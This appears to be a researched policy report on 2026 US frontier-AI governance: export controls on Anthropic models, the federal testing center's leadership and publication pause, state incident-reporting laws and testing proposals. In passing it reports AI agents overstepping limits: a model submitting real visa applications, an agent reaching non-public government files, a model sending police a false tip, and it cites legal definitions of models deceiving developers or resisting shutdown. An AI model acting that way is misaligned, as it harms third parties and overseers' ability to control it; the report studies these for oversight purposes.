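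If the testers did consider the original safeguards strong, their view is hard to reconcile with the order. The government had also helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch. According to teiss, a person close to Anthropic told reporters that the government had approved the release. CEPA, a foreign-policy think tank, described the model as "reviewed and cleared". No law provided for such a clearance, so any approval was informal. A developer could still conclude that a good result from Commerce's testers would not protect it from Commerce's export controls.

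Four House members, two from each party, wrote to Lutnick on 18 June to ask who had done the technical work behind the order. They also asked whether Commerce had tested other companies' models against the same standard and what Anthropic would have to do to end the restrictions (Rep. Liccardo's office, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026).

### How the letter bound Anthropic

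Lutnick used an is-informed letter, which binds one company immediately without a general rule. BIS usually sends such letters about sales to particular customers. For example, it might tell a chip company that it needs a license to supply a Chinese buyer that could be helping to develop weapons. The company has to stop the sale until BIS approves it. BIS keeps the letters confidential.

The letter to Anthropic required an "individually-validated license", meaning that BIS would have to approve specific exports on application. This is workable for a chip company with a few large customers but much less so for an online service with hundreds of millions of users, so the requirement was in practice a ban.

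One of the two legal grounds Commerce cited was section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act, which authorizes interim controls on emerging and foundational technologies that are essential to national security. Congress paired this power with a process in which several agencies identify such technologies and the public can comment. The four House members asked whether Commerce had completed that process before sending the letter and, if not, why it thought it could skip the process.

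The other ground was section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations, the rules that BIS administers under the Act. It allows BIS to require a license when the agency sees an unacceptable risk that an item will end up with military intelligence services in certain countries, such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown acknowledged that the models' reported hacking abilities gave Commerce some factual basis for this concern. But Commerce had never used the section to require a license for every foreign person in the world. Such a requirement covers users with no obvious connection to Chinese military intelligence, such as a British hospital using Fable 5 to summarize records.

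The letter applied to people inside the United States because releasing controlled technology to a foreign person there also counts as an export. The regulations call this a "deemed export" to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residence. US citizens and lawful permanent residents do not count as foreign persons.

Suppose a Canadian engineer on a work visa used Fable 5 in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Under Commerce's theory, her use meant that Anthropic had released the model to her, which counted as exporting it to Canada. The letter required a license for exports to any country, so Anthropic would have needed one even though nothing had left the building. Applied strictly, the order would have kept some of Anthropic's staff from working on the fix the government wanted.

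Anthropic's customers had a similar problem. Greenberg Traurig, another law firm, warned in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* that a company might have to control indirect use as well as direct logins. For example, if an American bank built Fable 5 into its programming tools, a foreign contractor could use the model without an Anthropic account.

### Whether using a model is an export

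The order's legality depended largely on what Commerce was controlling. Rozenshtein distinguished three possibilities:

| What Commerce might control | Whom the control would reach | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The model's weights | Foreign employees who handle the weights, and anyone abroad who receives a copy | Ordinary users never receive the weights |
| Dangerous answers | Foreign users who receive information needed for a controlled item, such as equipment for cyberattacks | Commerce would have to specify which answers and which items |
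| Any use of the model | Every foreign user | BIS had not treated remote use of software as an export |

Controlling the weights has the strongest legal basis. The Act defines technology to include information necessary to develop, produce or use an item, and the weights contain what someone needs to run the model. But Lutnick's letter named the models themselves, and Mayer Brown pointed out that it did not specify any item that the models were necessary to develop, produce or use. The regulations list "models" among the forms technology can take, but that word has been there since at least 1996 and was not written with AI models in mind.

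Commerce could have argued that some of Fable 5's answers count as technology, since instructions for a cyberattack might be necessary to use a controlled hacking tool. This would have avoided the question of whether access is an export, because the user plainly receives the answer. But most of the model's answers have nothing to do with hacking. To justify blocking all of them, Commerce would have had to show that Anthropic's safeguards could not reliably stop the dangerous ones, which the two sides disputed.

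Commerce's case was weakest on remote use. A user sends a prompt to a computer that Anthropic controls and gets text back. BIS issued advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 on cloud computing, in which customers use software on someone else's machines. According to Mayer Brown, BIS consistently held that remote access is not an export if the customer receives no technology or source code. Companies widely relied on these opinions, and BIS still had them on its website in June 2026.

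BIS had also explained in a 2016 rule that potential access to technology does not amount to releasing it. The regulations' distinction between source code and object code also hurts Commerce's case. Releasing source code, the instructions a programmer writes, to a foreign person in the United States can be a deemed export, but giving that person object code, the version a computer runs, is not. This exclusion applies even though a skilled person can sometimes work backward from object code to something like the source.

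Harvard Law Review expected Commerce to respond with an argument about distillation, in which someone asks a model a huge number of questions and trains another model on the answers. Anthropic has accused Chinese companies of copying its models' abilities this way. Distillation makes remote use of a model more like a transfer of technology than remote use of an ordinary program. But the order applied even to a person who asked only one question, which is far too few for distillation. Commerce could have addressed distillation with a narrower control, such as a limit on requests per customer.

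The Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS control foreigners' remote use of controlled American technology, passed the House in January 2026 and was still pending at the end of June. Mayer Brown took the bill as a sign that BIS did not already have this power. That inference is reasonable but not conclusive, because legislators sometimes propose a law to confirm a power an agency may already have.

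Commerce therefore had a strong case for using an is-informed letter, but a much weaker one for treating every foreign user's prompt as an export. It could also have openly changed its position on cloud services. Mayer Brown suggested that BIS identify the technical features that worried it and publish a control in a temporary category of its list. Other developers would then have known whether their models were covered.

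### The Legion lawsuit

Legion LegalTech, an American company in San Jose that makes drafting and case-management tools for lawyers, sued the government on 23 June in federal court in Washington. Some of its programmers are Canadians who work from Canada. The company said that losing Fable 5 had done "immediate, irreparable, and existential" harm, and asked the court to cancel the order. Anthropic did not join the suit.

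Legion's main argument was that the order exceeded Commerce's powers under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). Legion also argued that Fable 5 and its answers were "informational materials", which Congress protects from controls imposed under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. However, Commerce had cited the 2018 Act, which does not contain the same protection.

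The 2018 Act would have made the case harder to win, because it exempts BIS's export-control decisions from the general statute that companies usually use to challenge federal agencies in court. Legion would probably have had to show that Commerce had acted outside the law or violated the Constitution. Showing that Lutnick had explained himself poorly, or had overreacted to a minor bypass, might not have been enough.

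The court never decided these questions because Legion voluntarily dropped its claims after Commerce withdrew the order, as *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted* (Sawicki, 2026) reported on 7 July. When he sued, Legion's chief executive, Arthur Rothrock, worried that the government could do the same to another company, such as OpenAI, and the case produced no ruling that would prevent that.

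### Cooperation under pressure

OpenAI limited a release that month without receiving a public order. On 26 June, the day Lutnick partly cleared Mythos 5, it released GPT-5.6 to a short list of partners that the government had approved, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. Before the release, OpenAI had shown the government what the model could do, and it restricted the first release at the government's request. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) also reports the request.

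In an announcement quoted by Mayer Brown, OpenAI called this a "short-term step" toward wider availability in the following weeks, while it worked out a repeatable process with the administration. Axios reported that OpenAI also said the government's reviews were not sustainable. OpenAI may have agreed because it expected a quick review or shared the government's concerns, but it had also just seen Anthropic lose two models after reportedly refusing a request to withdraw one.

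Anthropic promised closer cooperation with the government when it announced the end of the controls. For models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, it would give the government expanded early access to the model and its safeguards, and assign technical staff to work with the testers. It would also report serious jailbreaks quickly and provide computing power for government research. Some of this continued earlier work with the center. Lutnick had already written in his second letter that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases".

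Lutnick's letter relied on the 2018 Act rather than Trump's order of 2 June, so it did not contradict the order's disclaimer of mandatory licensing. But it made the disclaimer less useful to developers. A company could still refuse a voluntary review, but it now knew that Commerce could require a license to serve foreign users, and that complying might mean shutting down the model for Americans too.

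BIS would have trouble using this power against a company that could reliably separate American from foreign users, since the company could keep serving the Americans. The power would be even less useful against an open-weight model that people around the world had already downloaded. Neither situation applied to Anthropic in June. After the controls ended, the company said it was still coordinating with the government on giving Mythos 5 to more partners in the United States and abroad.

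## Leadership, publication and independence of the center, April to December 2026

The center was on its second new director since April when its testers examined Anthropic's safeguards in June 2026. White House officials had reportedly just told the center to stop publishing its reviews of AI models. By November the center had another new name and still no permanent director, and some of its officials were reportedly answering to the White House. Much of the evidence comes from unnamed officials, some of whom may have taken sides in the dispute over who should test models.

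### Three heads in three months

In April 2026 Commerce chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, to run the center. Unnamed people told the Washington Post that Burns started work on Monday 20 April and that the White House pushed him out that Thursday, according to Slashdot's *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days* (2026). They said officials were concerned about his time at Anthropic, which the Pentagon had designated a supply-chain risk in March.

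*Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026), also citing unnamed sources, reported that the department picked someone else while Burns was still in onboarding. A Commerce official described the episode more mildly, thanking Burns and saying the department had decided to go in a different direction.

The accounts differ about who made the decision, though they may differ little about the four days, since a new employee can be both at work and in onboarding during the same week. If the Post's sources were right, the White House overruled Commerce's choice to lead a unit inside NIST. Excluding people who had worked at Anthropic would leave fewer good candidates, since many people who know how to test frontier models have worked for the companies that build them.

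Commerce replaced Burns with Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term. Fall was director when the center announced its agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May. On 20 July Commerce confirmed that he was resigning but gave no reason, according to Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?* An unnamed Commerce official told Axios that the department had always intended Fall's appointment to be temporary. The April statement that Mitchell quoted had called him "the next Director" and mentioned no time limit.

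Arvind Raman then became acting director. He had been engineering dean at Purdue University and had taken office as NIST's director three weeks earlier, on 30 June. Commerce told Axios in July that it expected to name a permanent director within weeks, but the post was still vacant almost sixteen weeks later, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, published on 8 November. Commerce appears not to have appointed anyone by the end of that month.

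Raman also runs the rest of NIST, so the center has had no full-time head to recruit staff or defend its work. But Commerce advises the security agencies through him on the classified tests under Executive Order 14409, so the center's head has a direct part in that advice as long as he holds both jobs.

### The instruction to stop publishing

On 9 June the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told the center to pause its public reports on AI models while agencies carried out Trump's order. The Journal's unnamed sources identified National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross as one of the officials who gave the instruction, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The center could still test models and work with other agencies.

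The Journal linked the pause to growing concern that people might use models such as Anthropic's Mythos for cyberattacks or biological weapons. No official appears to have given that reason publicly. A White House spokeswoman answered the Journal with a general statement about the many agencies working on AI policy.

The concern is a better reason to withhold some findings than others. A report explaining how to get past a model's safeguards could help an attacker, but a score on a hacking test would help much less. But scores could help reveal the NSA's secret threshold. Suppose the center published hacking scores of 40 percent for one model and 57 percent for another, and people learned that the NSA had classed only the second as a covered frontier model. They could then guess roughly where the threshold lay.

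Officials therefore had some reason to pause publication until they had decided what to keep secret, but they gave no public end date. In September the administration was still working out how to implement the order's testing framework, so a pause that lasts until officials have carried out the order could be long.

The pause also weakened the center's position in the dispute over testing. The Journal described Trump's order as a win for Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Cairncross, while some officials complained that it gave a new group the work the center was already doing. If the center could not publish, it would have more trouble showing people outside government that it was doing this work well.

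### What Congress asked

Senator Ted Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, objected in a letter dated 26 June. Budd (2026) addressed the letter to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office. He only copied Commerce Secretary Lutnick, which suggests he thought the White House had made the decision.

Budd asked the two officials to let the center continue its work and, "to the extent possible", publish its research. He praised the NSA's cyber expertise and wanted the agency and the center to work together. He also argued that the center's reports on DeepSeek had helped American businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models. Budd cited the Journal's article as his source for the pause, so his letter does not independently confirm it.

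Members of Congress began asking in August why the center had stopped publishing its reports, according to the Associated Press. The AP did not name the members or report an answer, and neither the White House nor Commerce appears to have given one publicly. In November the White House did not respond to the AP's specific questions about the center, but sent a statement about the new Super Intelligence Force and a report on risks that Trump had commissioned from his science and technology advisers.

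### Which models the pause covered

The center published two more assessments after the Journal's report. It finished assessing the Chinese model GLM-5.2 on 8 July and released the results on 17 July, more than five weeks after news of the pause (CAISI, 2026). The assessment gives the developer's market value as of 17 July, so it was not an old document that officials had overlooked. The center's joint assessment with Britain of Kimi K3 followed about a week later.

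Officials may therefore have meant the pause to cover only American models, or only those that developers share with the center before release. This would fit their reported concern about Mythos. It would also explain the questions from Congress, because the center had published two assessments of Chinese models shortly before August.

CAISI still published some results on American models. Its full report on GLM-5.2 gives Mythos Preview's score for building browser attacks, the kind of ability that had worried the White House. Apparently the center could publish such scores for comparison in a report about a Chinese model.

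A pause limited to American models would have interrupted little regular publishing, because the center's main public reviews of those models dated from 2024. Officials may have stopped reviews that the center planned to publish, but no public account identifies any.

The center stopped publishing its regular assessments after July, even those of Chinese models. On 24 November, NIST's page for the center still featured the GLM-5.2 assessment under its news. The Associated Press was therefore right that publication had stopped, if it meant assessments of particular models, but the center was still producing other work, such as its incident-readiness practices and the chemistry test it developed with Scale AI.

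Most likely, officials restricted reviews of American models in June, and the assessments of Chinese models lapsed later for reasons that nobody has explained publicly. The gap after July does not prove that officials had extended the pause to Chinese models. It had lasted about three and a half months by the time of the Associated Press report, and the center had gone at least that long without an assessment before publishing its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro in May. The center had also lost staff.

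### A third name and a second set of managers

On 29 September Trump signed Executive Order 14434, which directs federal agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in official communications. The order also covers websites and policy documents but not statutes, according to STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026). By 12 October news reports were using the center's third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Its duties remained essentially the same.

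On 12 October the technology news site The Information, citing an unnamed White House official, reported that the administration planned to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. The official said coordination problems with Commerce showed that the center's leaders needed to be closer to decisions on AI, according to a summary carried by CNA.

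An unnamed senior Commerce official told The Information that Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross six months earlier to help manage the center. That would have been around April, the month Burns was removed. The invitation could explain how Cairncross, who is outside NIST's normal chain of command, was able to tell the center in June to stop publishing.

Both officials had reason to favor their own side. The White House official blamed Commerce for the move, while the Commerce official's account suggests that Lutnick shared control willingly. No public documents support either account, and The Information did not name the three officials.

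The Associated Press (AP) reported on 8 November that the center's officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Its sources were two former government officials, who requested anonymity to avoid repercussions for current staff. The AP did not name the office, so this may have been part of the move reported in October or a separate arrangement. It is also unclear whether the three officials ever moved.

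The center has no legal independence, although the Associated Press called it "an independent division" of Commerce. Its leaders answer to Commerce's political appointees. Any independence it had came from custom at NIST, where scientists usually design their own measurements and publish their methods. An informal reporting line could weaken that custom without any change in law, and could also make it harder for Congress to find out who had ordered a report withheld.

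### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October, about a week before the reported plan to move the officials, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal AI policy. It is led by Jay Clayton, who became Director of National Intelligence in August. Clayton chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission during Trump's first term.

Trump named three officials to lead the task force with Clayton and said it would report to him and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to the Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). The other names come from press accounts. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* described a charter reported by other media, and Carter's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (2026) also named Bessent.

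| Person | Position | Reported role |
|---|---|---|
| Jay Clayton | Director of National Intelligence | Chair |
| Andrew Ferguson | Chairman of the Federal Trade Commission | Vice chair |
| Emil Michael | Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering | Vice chair |
| Scott Kupor | Director of the Office of Personnel Management, which oversees the federal workforce | Vice chair |
| JD Vance | Vice President | Member |
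| Pete Hegseth | Defense Secretary | Member |
| Scott Bessent | Treasury Secretary | Member |
| David Sacks | Former White House AI adviser | Outside participant |
| Condoleezza Rice | Former Secretary of State | Outside participant |

None of these people represents Commerce. The accounts do not mention Lutnick, Raman, Kratsios or Cairncross, although the full list is not public and could include any of them. Hindustan Times named some of the agencies the Force would work with, such as the Justice Department and Homeland Security, but did not name Commerce. However, the Force's report is supposed to cover standards for advanced models, which is NIST's specialty, so the Force may well need the center's help.

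Trump has not explained what powers the Force has, as The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* pointed out. The Force's main known task is to report within 120 days on AI's risks and what the government should do about them, including how companies should report security incidents. If the 120 days began when Trump announced the Force on 4 October, the report is due on 1 February 2027. They may have begun later, because the White House said in November that Trump had "formally established" the Force. If they began on 8 November, for example, the report would be due on 8 March.

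Clayton told the Wall Street Journal that he expected oversight to develop through discussion, much as risk models in finance developed with help from regulators. He also said the Force would consider what Congress might do. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, objected that the initiative lacked a lasting strategy backed by Congress.

In the spring, Commerce officials had resisted a proposal for a model-testing center under the Director of National Intelligence. Clayton's appointment does not create such a center, since the Force's known task is to write recommendations, not to test models. But intelligence agencies still wanted a larger role in evaluating models, according to a Washington Post report described in Outlook India's *Trump Names Jay Clayton To Lead New ‘Super Intelligence Force’ On AI*. The Force could recommend giving them one.

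### Scientific independence and political influence

Critics told the Associated Press that closer White House control could politicize the center's decisions and lead officials to change or suppress findings to please the AI industry. Others thought the center might gain prominence and perhaps money by working more closely with Trump's advisers.

Direct access to the White House would help most when a finding is urgent. A tester who discovers that a model can break into hospital networks needs to quickly reach someone who can warn the hospitals. Sending the result up through NIST and Commerce could delay that warning. White House officials may also listen more closely to testers they work with every day.

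The center may already have had some influence without moving, through its tests of Anthropic's safeguards during the export-control talks. Despite the reported changes, by November it still had no permanent director and had apparently received no additional funding.

There is more evidence of political control, although much of it comes from unnamed sources. These sources attributed Burns's removal, the deletion of the May announcement and the pause in publication to the White House. The evidence so far concerns who leads the center and what it may publish, and no public account describes an official changing a test result.

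Amos Toh of the Brennan Center told the Associated Press that the appointments of Clayton and Michael showed the administration treating model safety as a national-security matter requiring secrecy. He thought this approach overshadowed risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights. The Force includes the head of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer-protection law, and civil liberties are reportedly among its subjects. But its members could study those risks thoroughly and still keep the evidence from the public.

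Whether the center publishes probably matters more than whom it reports to. If it answered to Kratsios but published its methods and results, outside researchers could repeat some of the tests and might catch a distorted finding. They could not if the center stayed fully under NIST's control but published nothing. The public would then depend more on evaluators chosen by the AI companies, which can limit those evaluators' access or stop using them.

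## What developers must report in late 2026, and to whom

At the start of December 2026, no federal law required a frontier developer to tell Commerce about its training runs, test results or safety incidents. BIS never finished its quarterly reporting rule, though it could still send developers one-off surveys. Developers share models with NIST's center by agreement. Most of the specific reporting duties come from the laws of three states, and two of those laws don't take effect until 1 January 2027.

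### What federal law covers

*Explainer-Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026) describes the general business laws that apply to some AI incidents. A publicly traded company must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors. Health and financial companies must report some leaks of personal data, and all 50 states have laws on data breaches. The Federal Trade Commission can pursue a company that misrepresents how safe its AI is. But a developer that sees alarming behavior in a test may have no clear duty to disclose it if no data leaked and no investor or customer was harmed.

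President Trump's Super Intelligence Force took a different position on 9 October, when it responded to an incident Anthropic had just disclosed. A model Anthropic was testing had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through a real State Department website after the practice form it was supposed to fill out failed to load. The Force said that AI companies must disclose and remedy such incidents, and called this a national-security obligation.

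The Force's statement did not specify a penalty or a way to enforce the obligation, according to *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026), a summary of Axios' report that also mentions no statute. Eight days after the October statement, the Force's head, Jay Clayton, still described mandatory reporting as under consideration, so the statement is better understood as a demand than as a law.

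### The three state laws

California, New York and Illinois have passed very similar laws. They apply to "frontier developers", which train models with more than 10^26 operations, the general threshold President Biden used in 2023. The states count later fine-tuning along with the original training, so a developer cannot avoid the threshold by training one model in stages. Frontier developers have additional duties if their corporate group had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, which makes them "large" frontier developers.

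The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) lists four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- Someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke such deception do not count.

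A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also give expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carry out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade human control.

The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which rewrote the RAISE Act, and the Senate-passed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* contain the same list. These definitions are narrow. If a foreign spy copied a frontier model's weights, the theft by itself would not be reportable under the first item, because it would not have hurt anyone.

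| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In effect | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; safety frameworks and audits from 2028 |
| Who must report incidents | All frontier developers | All frontier developers | All frontier developers |
| Deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after determining that an incident occurred, or learning enough to reasonably believe it did | 72 hours after learning enough to reasonably believe an incident occurred |
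| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The state's emergency management and homeland security agency, and the Attorney General |
| Penalty | Up to $1 million per violation, for large developers | Up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones | The Attorney General and the emergency agency enforce the law; private parties cannot sue under it |
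| Federal reporting accepted instead | If the state office designates an equivalent | If the state office designates an equivalent | If the equivalent also requires independent audits |

All three states also require developers to tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours about any incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. In New York, this warning does not replace the 72-hour report (Infobae, *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas*, 2026).

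California requires both large and smaller frontier developers to report incidents, but its penalty clause covers only large ones, so the state cannot use that clause to fine a smaller developer for failing to report. The maximum fine is modest even for a large developer, since $1 million is at most 0.2 percent of the revenue that qualifies a company as large. New York has added some enforcement capacity. It opened a registration portal on 10 November, and its Attorney General announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit a week later, according to the National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

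Large developers must also send each state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risks from internal use of their models, normally every three months. When they release a model, they must publish summaries of their risk assessments and disclose how much outside evaluators took part, though they can redact trade secrets and security information. These disclosures are probably the closest existing substitute for the test results that BIS wanted to collect. BIS had also proposed requiring advance notice of training runs, which California does not require.

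Three state laws can have a national effect because a developer is unlikely to build a separate reporting system for each state. The law firm analysis *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026) calls them a de facto national standard. Congress could still override them, or a court could strike them down.

### An Australian incident as a test

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent reached non-public files on an Australian government portal. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the breach by the count in TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*

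If the portal had belonged to an American agency, no general federal law would have required OpenAI to report the incident. The rule on disclosure to investors would not have applied, because OpenAI was still privately held. A data-breach law might have applied if the files contained certain personal information, but the duty to report could have fallen on the agency rather than OpenAI.

The state laws would probably not have required a report either. No death, injury or billion-dollar loss is known to have occurred. OpenAI would have had to report only if the agent had deceived the company to get around its controls, and had done so in a way that showed a materially greater catastrophic risk. Reaching files without permission does not establish that.

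Assuming the incident qualified and all three laws were already in force, a report on 10 September would have met California's 15-day deadline only if OpenAI had discovered the incident on 26 August or later. The same report would have missed the 72-hour deadlines in New York and Illinois by at least a week, even if OpenAI had learned of the incident as late as 31 August.

The report would also have gone to a state office, which might then have warned the portal's operator. California's general reporting duty does not require the developer to tell the organization whose system its model entered, and an organization that does not know about a breach cannot check what else was affected.

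None of these deadlines covers the time before a developer notices an incident. One of Anthropic's models sent a false tip to Philadelphia police on 18 July, and the company did not detect it for 72 days. California partly addresses this by requiring large developers to publish a plan for identifying critical incidents and to follow it. A company that promised close monitoring and didn't do it could face a penalty, but the law sets no minimum standard for monitoring.

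### What developers report by choice

On 16 October, NIST, the NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents during training and evaluation. Their definition of a "control incident" would fit the Australian case better than the state definitions do. It covers significant actions that an agent takes without instruction and that compromise its operator's controls, even if they affect nobody outside the company, according to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026).

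The agencies also encourage developers to share near-misses, events that could easily have become incidents. These can reveal a weak safeguard before the weakness leads to damage. Developers should preserve evidence, reconstruct what the agent did and find the cause before restarting the agent. The definition excludes cases caused primarily by an attacker's instructions, so hijacking an agent through a malicious email would generally count as an ordinary cybersecurity incident.

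Developers had made broader promises two weeks earlier. On 29 September the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI signed a one-page accord at the White House. According to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, they committed to "four layers of controls and audits", including internal evaluations, audits by an outside firm and reviews by each company's board. The accord also calls for a board committee to oversee this work and for companies to meet regularly to set safety standards.

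Trump called the commitments "morally binding", but the accord is voluntary and carries no legal penalty. Its audits also differ from reports to the government. MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness* reports that Scott Kupor, a vice chair of the Force, suggested that auditors could report to company boards while officials remained able to check the companies' claims. Under that arrangement, the government might learn of a serious finding only if it asked or the company volunteered it.

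The Federal Trade Commission could bring a deception case against a company that publicly claimed to have completed an audit it had never commissioned. Such a case would punish the false claim but would not give the government a right to every audit report.

### Plans for federal incident reporting

The Force held its first meeting on 15 October and put Emil Michael, the Defense Department's research chief, in charge of reporting and response. He was to develop ways for companies to give the government "early warnings and systemized notifications" of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other problems, according to CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews*. The Force discussed no new laws or rules, according to the White House account reported in NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*.

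On 17 October Clayton called incident reporting a central priority. MeriTalk (2026) reported that he described the government as "the cop on the beat" and said developers were responsible when their products hacked other people's websites. He also wanted frank discussion between companies and government that would not hold back development. These aims may conflict, since a company may be less frank with an official who might punish it.

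Members of Congress have proposed several legal duties. A bill from Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, would require developers of the most capable models to report dangerous activity to Commerce within seven days of discovering it. Reportable events include attempts to resist shutdown, stolen weights and signs that a model can speed up the development of stronger AI, according to the Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*. Unlike state laws, the bill would require developers to report stolen weights even if the theft has not injured anyone. Commerce would have to tell congressional leaders about the most serious incidents within 48 hours.

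Representative Lori Trahan was revising her FRONTIER Act in November to expand incident reporting. The new version would override only state laws weaker than the federal law, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Her Republican co-author had not agreed to the changes. Senator Maria Cantwell, in line to chair the Senate Commerce Committee, had also called for mandatory reporting.

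House Democratic committee leaders asked five developers to report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours of detecting them, according to Legal 500's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* (2026). The request is not legally binding, but Democrats won control of both chambers in November and will be able to issue subpoenas from January. Passing a law will be harder, because they will have 56 Senate seats, four short of the 60 votes most bills need, and Trump could veto anything they pass.

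### Who should receive the reports

NIST is the strongest candidate among civilian agencies to receive these reports. Its staff understand model testing, it cannot punish a developer, and it could turn individual reports into advice for other companies. But NIST cannot order a dangerous agent shut down or defend a network that the agent has attacked. A developer might also want a legal guarantee that its report would not reach the export-control staff at BIS.

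The security agencies could act faster. If an agent broke into a power company, CISA could help the operator while the NSA looked for similar activity on government networks. But reports held by intelligence agencies might become classified, making it harder for other developers to learn from them. Anthropic's supply-chain designation also gives it reason to be wary of a process designed at the Defense Department, but the company still reported its visa incident to the government in October.

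Sending reports to several agencies would combine these strengths but put more copies of sensitive information at risk. Moran would make Commerce the main recipient and let it share reports with intelligence and law enforcement agencies where appropriate. This seems better than making the developer decide during an incident which agency needs to know.

**Confidentiality.** California, New York and Illinois exempt incident reports from their public-records laws and plan to publish anonymized summaries. There are so few large frontier developers that readers may often be able to guess which company a summary describes. All three states can share reports with other agencies, and New York's exemption continues to apply after its office shares a report. The affected organization needs a warning even if the report stays secret.

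A frank incident report describes what failed and when engineers knew about it, and Hoefer notes that this could also help a prosecutor or someone suing the company. In Illinois, the Attorney General both receives incident reports and enforces the law. California does not expressly bar its Attorney General from using a report as evidence. In aviation, pilots can report safety problems confidentially to NASA, and the Federal Aviation Administration generally cannot use those reports to punish them, except in cases involving accidents or crimes. A similar rule for AI could prevent a report from being used against the company while letting investigators prove the same facts from other evidence. If they could not use other evidence, a company could escape punishment by reporting its own misconduct.

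A developer that learns of a reportable incident on the morning of Monday 4 January 2027 must file with New York's office and both Illinois recipients by Thursday morning, and with California by 19 January. The filings require nearly the same contents, so the duplicate paperwork is a small burden. Applying slightly different legal tests during an emergency may be harder.

The states' provisions for accepting federal reporting could reduce this duplication. California and New York may designate a federal law or guidance document if its reporting standards are at least substantially equivalent to their own. A developer that chose to comply this way would violate state law if it broke the federal guidance, even if the guidance was voluntary at the federal level. But Moran's seven-day deadline would probably satisfy only California, because New York and Illinois require reports within 72 hours.

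## Where testing should sit: the proposals and the arguments

At the start of December 2026, no law settled which agency should test frontier models, so a president could undo the existing arrangements without Congress. Commerce's center lacked what FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* called "a formal authorization from Congress", and an executive order gave the NSA the lead on cyber tests.

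Members of Congress had proposed writing the center into law, requiring developers to submit to tests at the Energy Department, and creating a new department for AI. None of these bills had passed. Any not passed before the new Congress begins on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them under Democratic majorities.

### Writing the center into law

Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, told a House hearing in January 2026 that it was "unhealthy" for each administration to create a new agency for this work. He also argued that the center's tests would help the regulators of particular industries, according to MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI*.

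His AI Security and Innovation Act, H.R. 9363, would establish the center inside NIST. The House Science Committee approved it 29–0 on 25 June, but the full House does not appear to have voted on it. The version drafted for the committee's meeting, *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), would let the center run classified or unclassified tests by voluntary agreement but give it no power to regulate. The center would have 180 days to publish a definition of the AI systems it covers, so developers could read the criteria, which they cannot do with the NSA's classified threshold.

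The bill would exempt information that companies give the center from public-records requests. It would also bar any government from using that information to regulate the company's related activities, which partly answers developers' worry about the center sharing a department with BIS. But this clause covers only what a company gives the center, and the Fable 5 bypass that led to June's export-control order came from researchers at Amazon, so the clause might not have helped Anthropic.

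Obernolte wants continuity, but his bill would end the center's legal mandate after five years, still a year longer than a presidential term, unless Congress renewed it.

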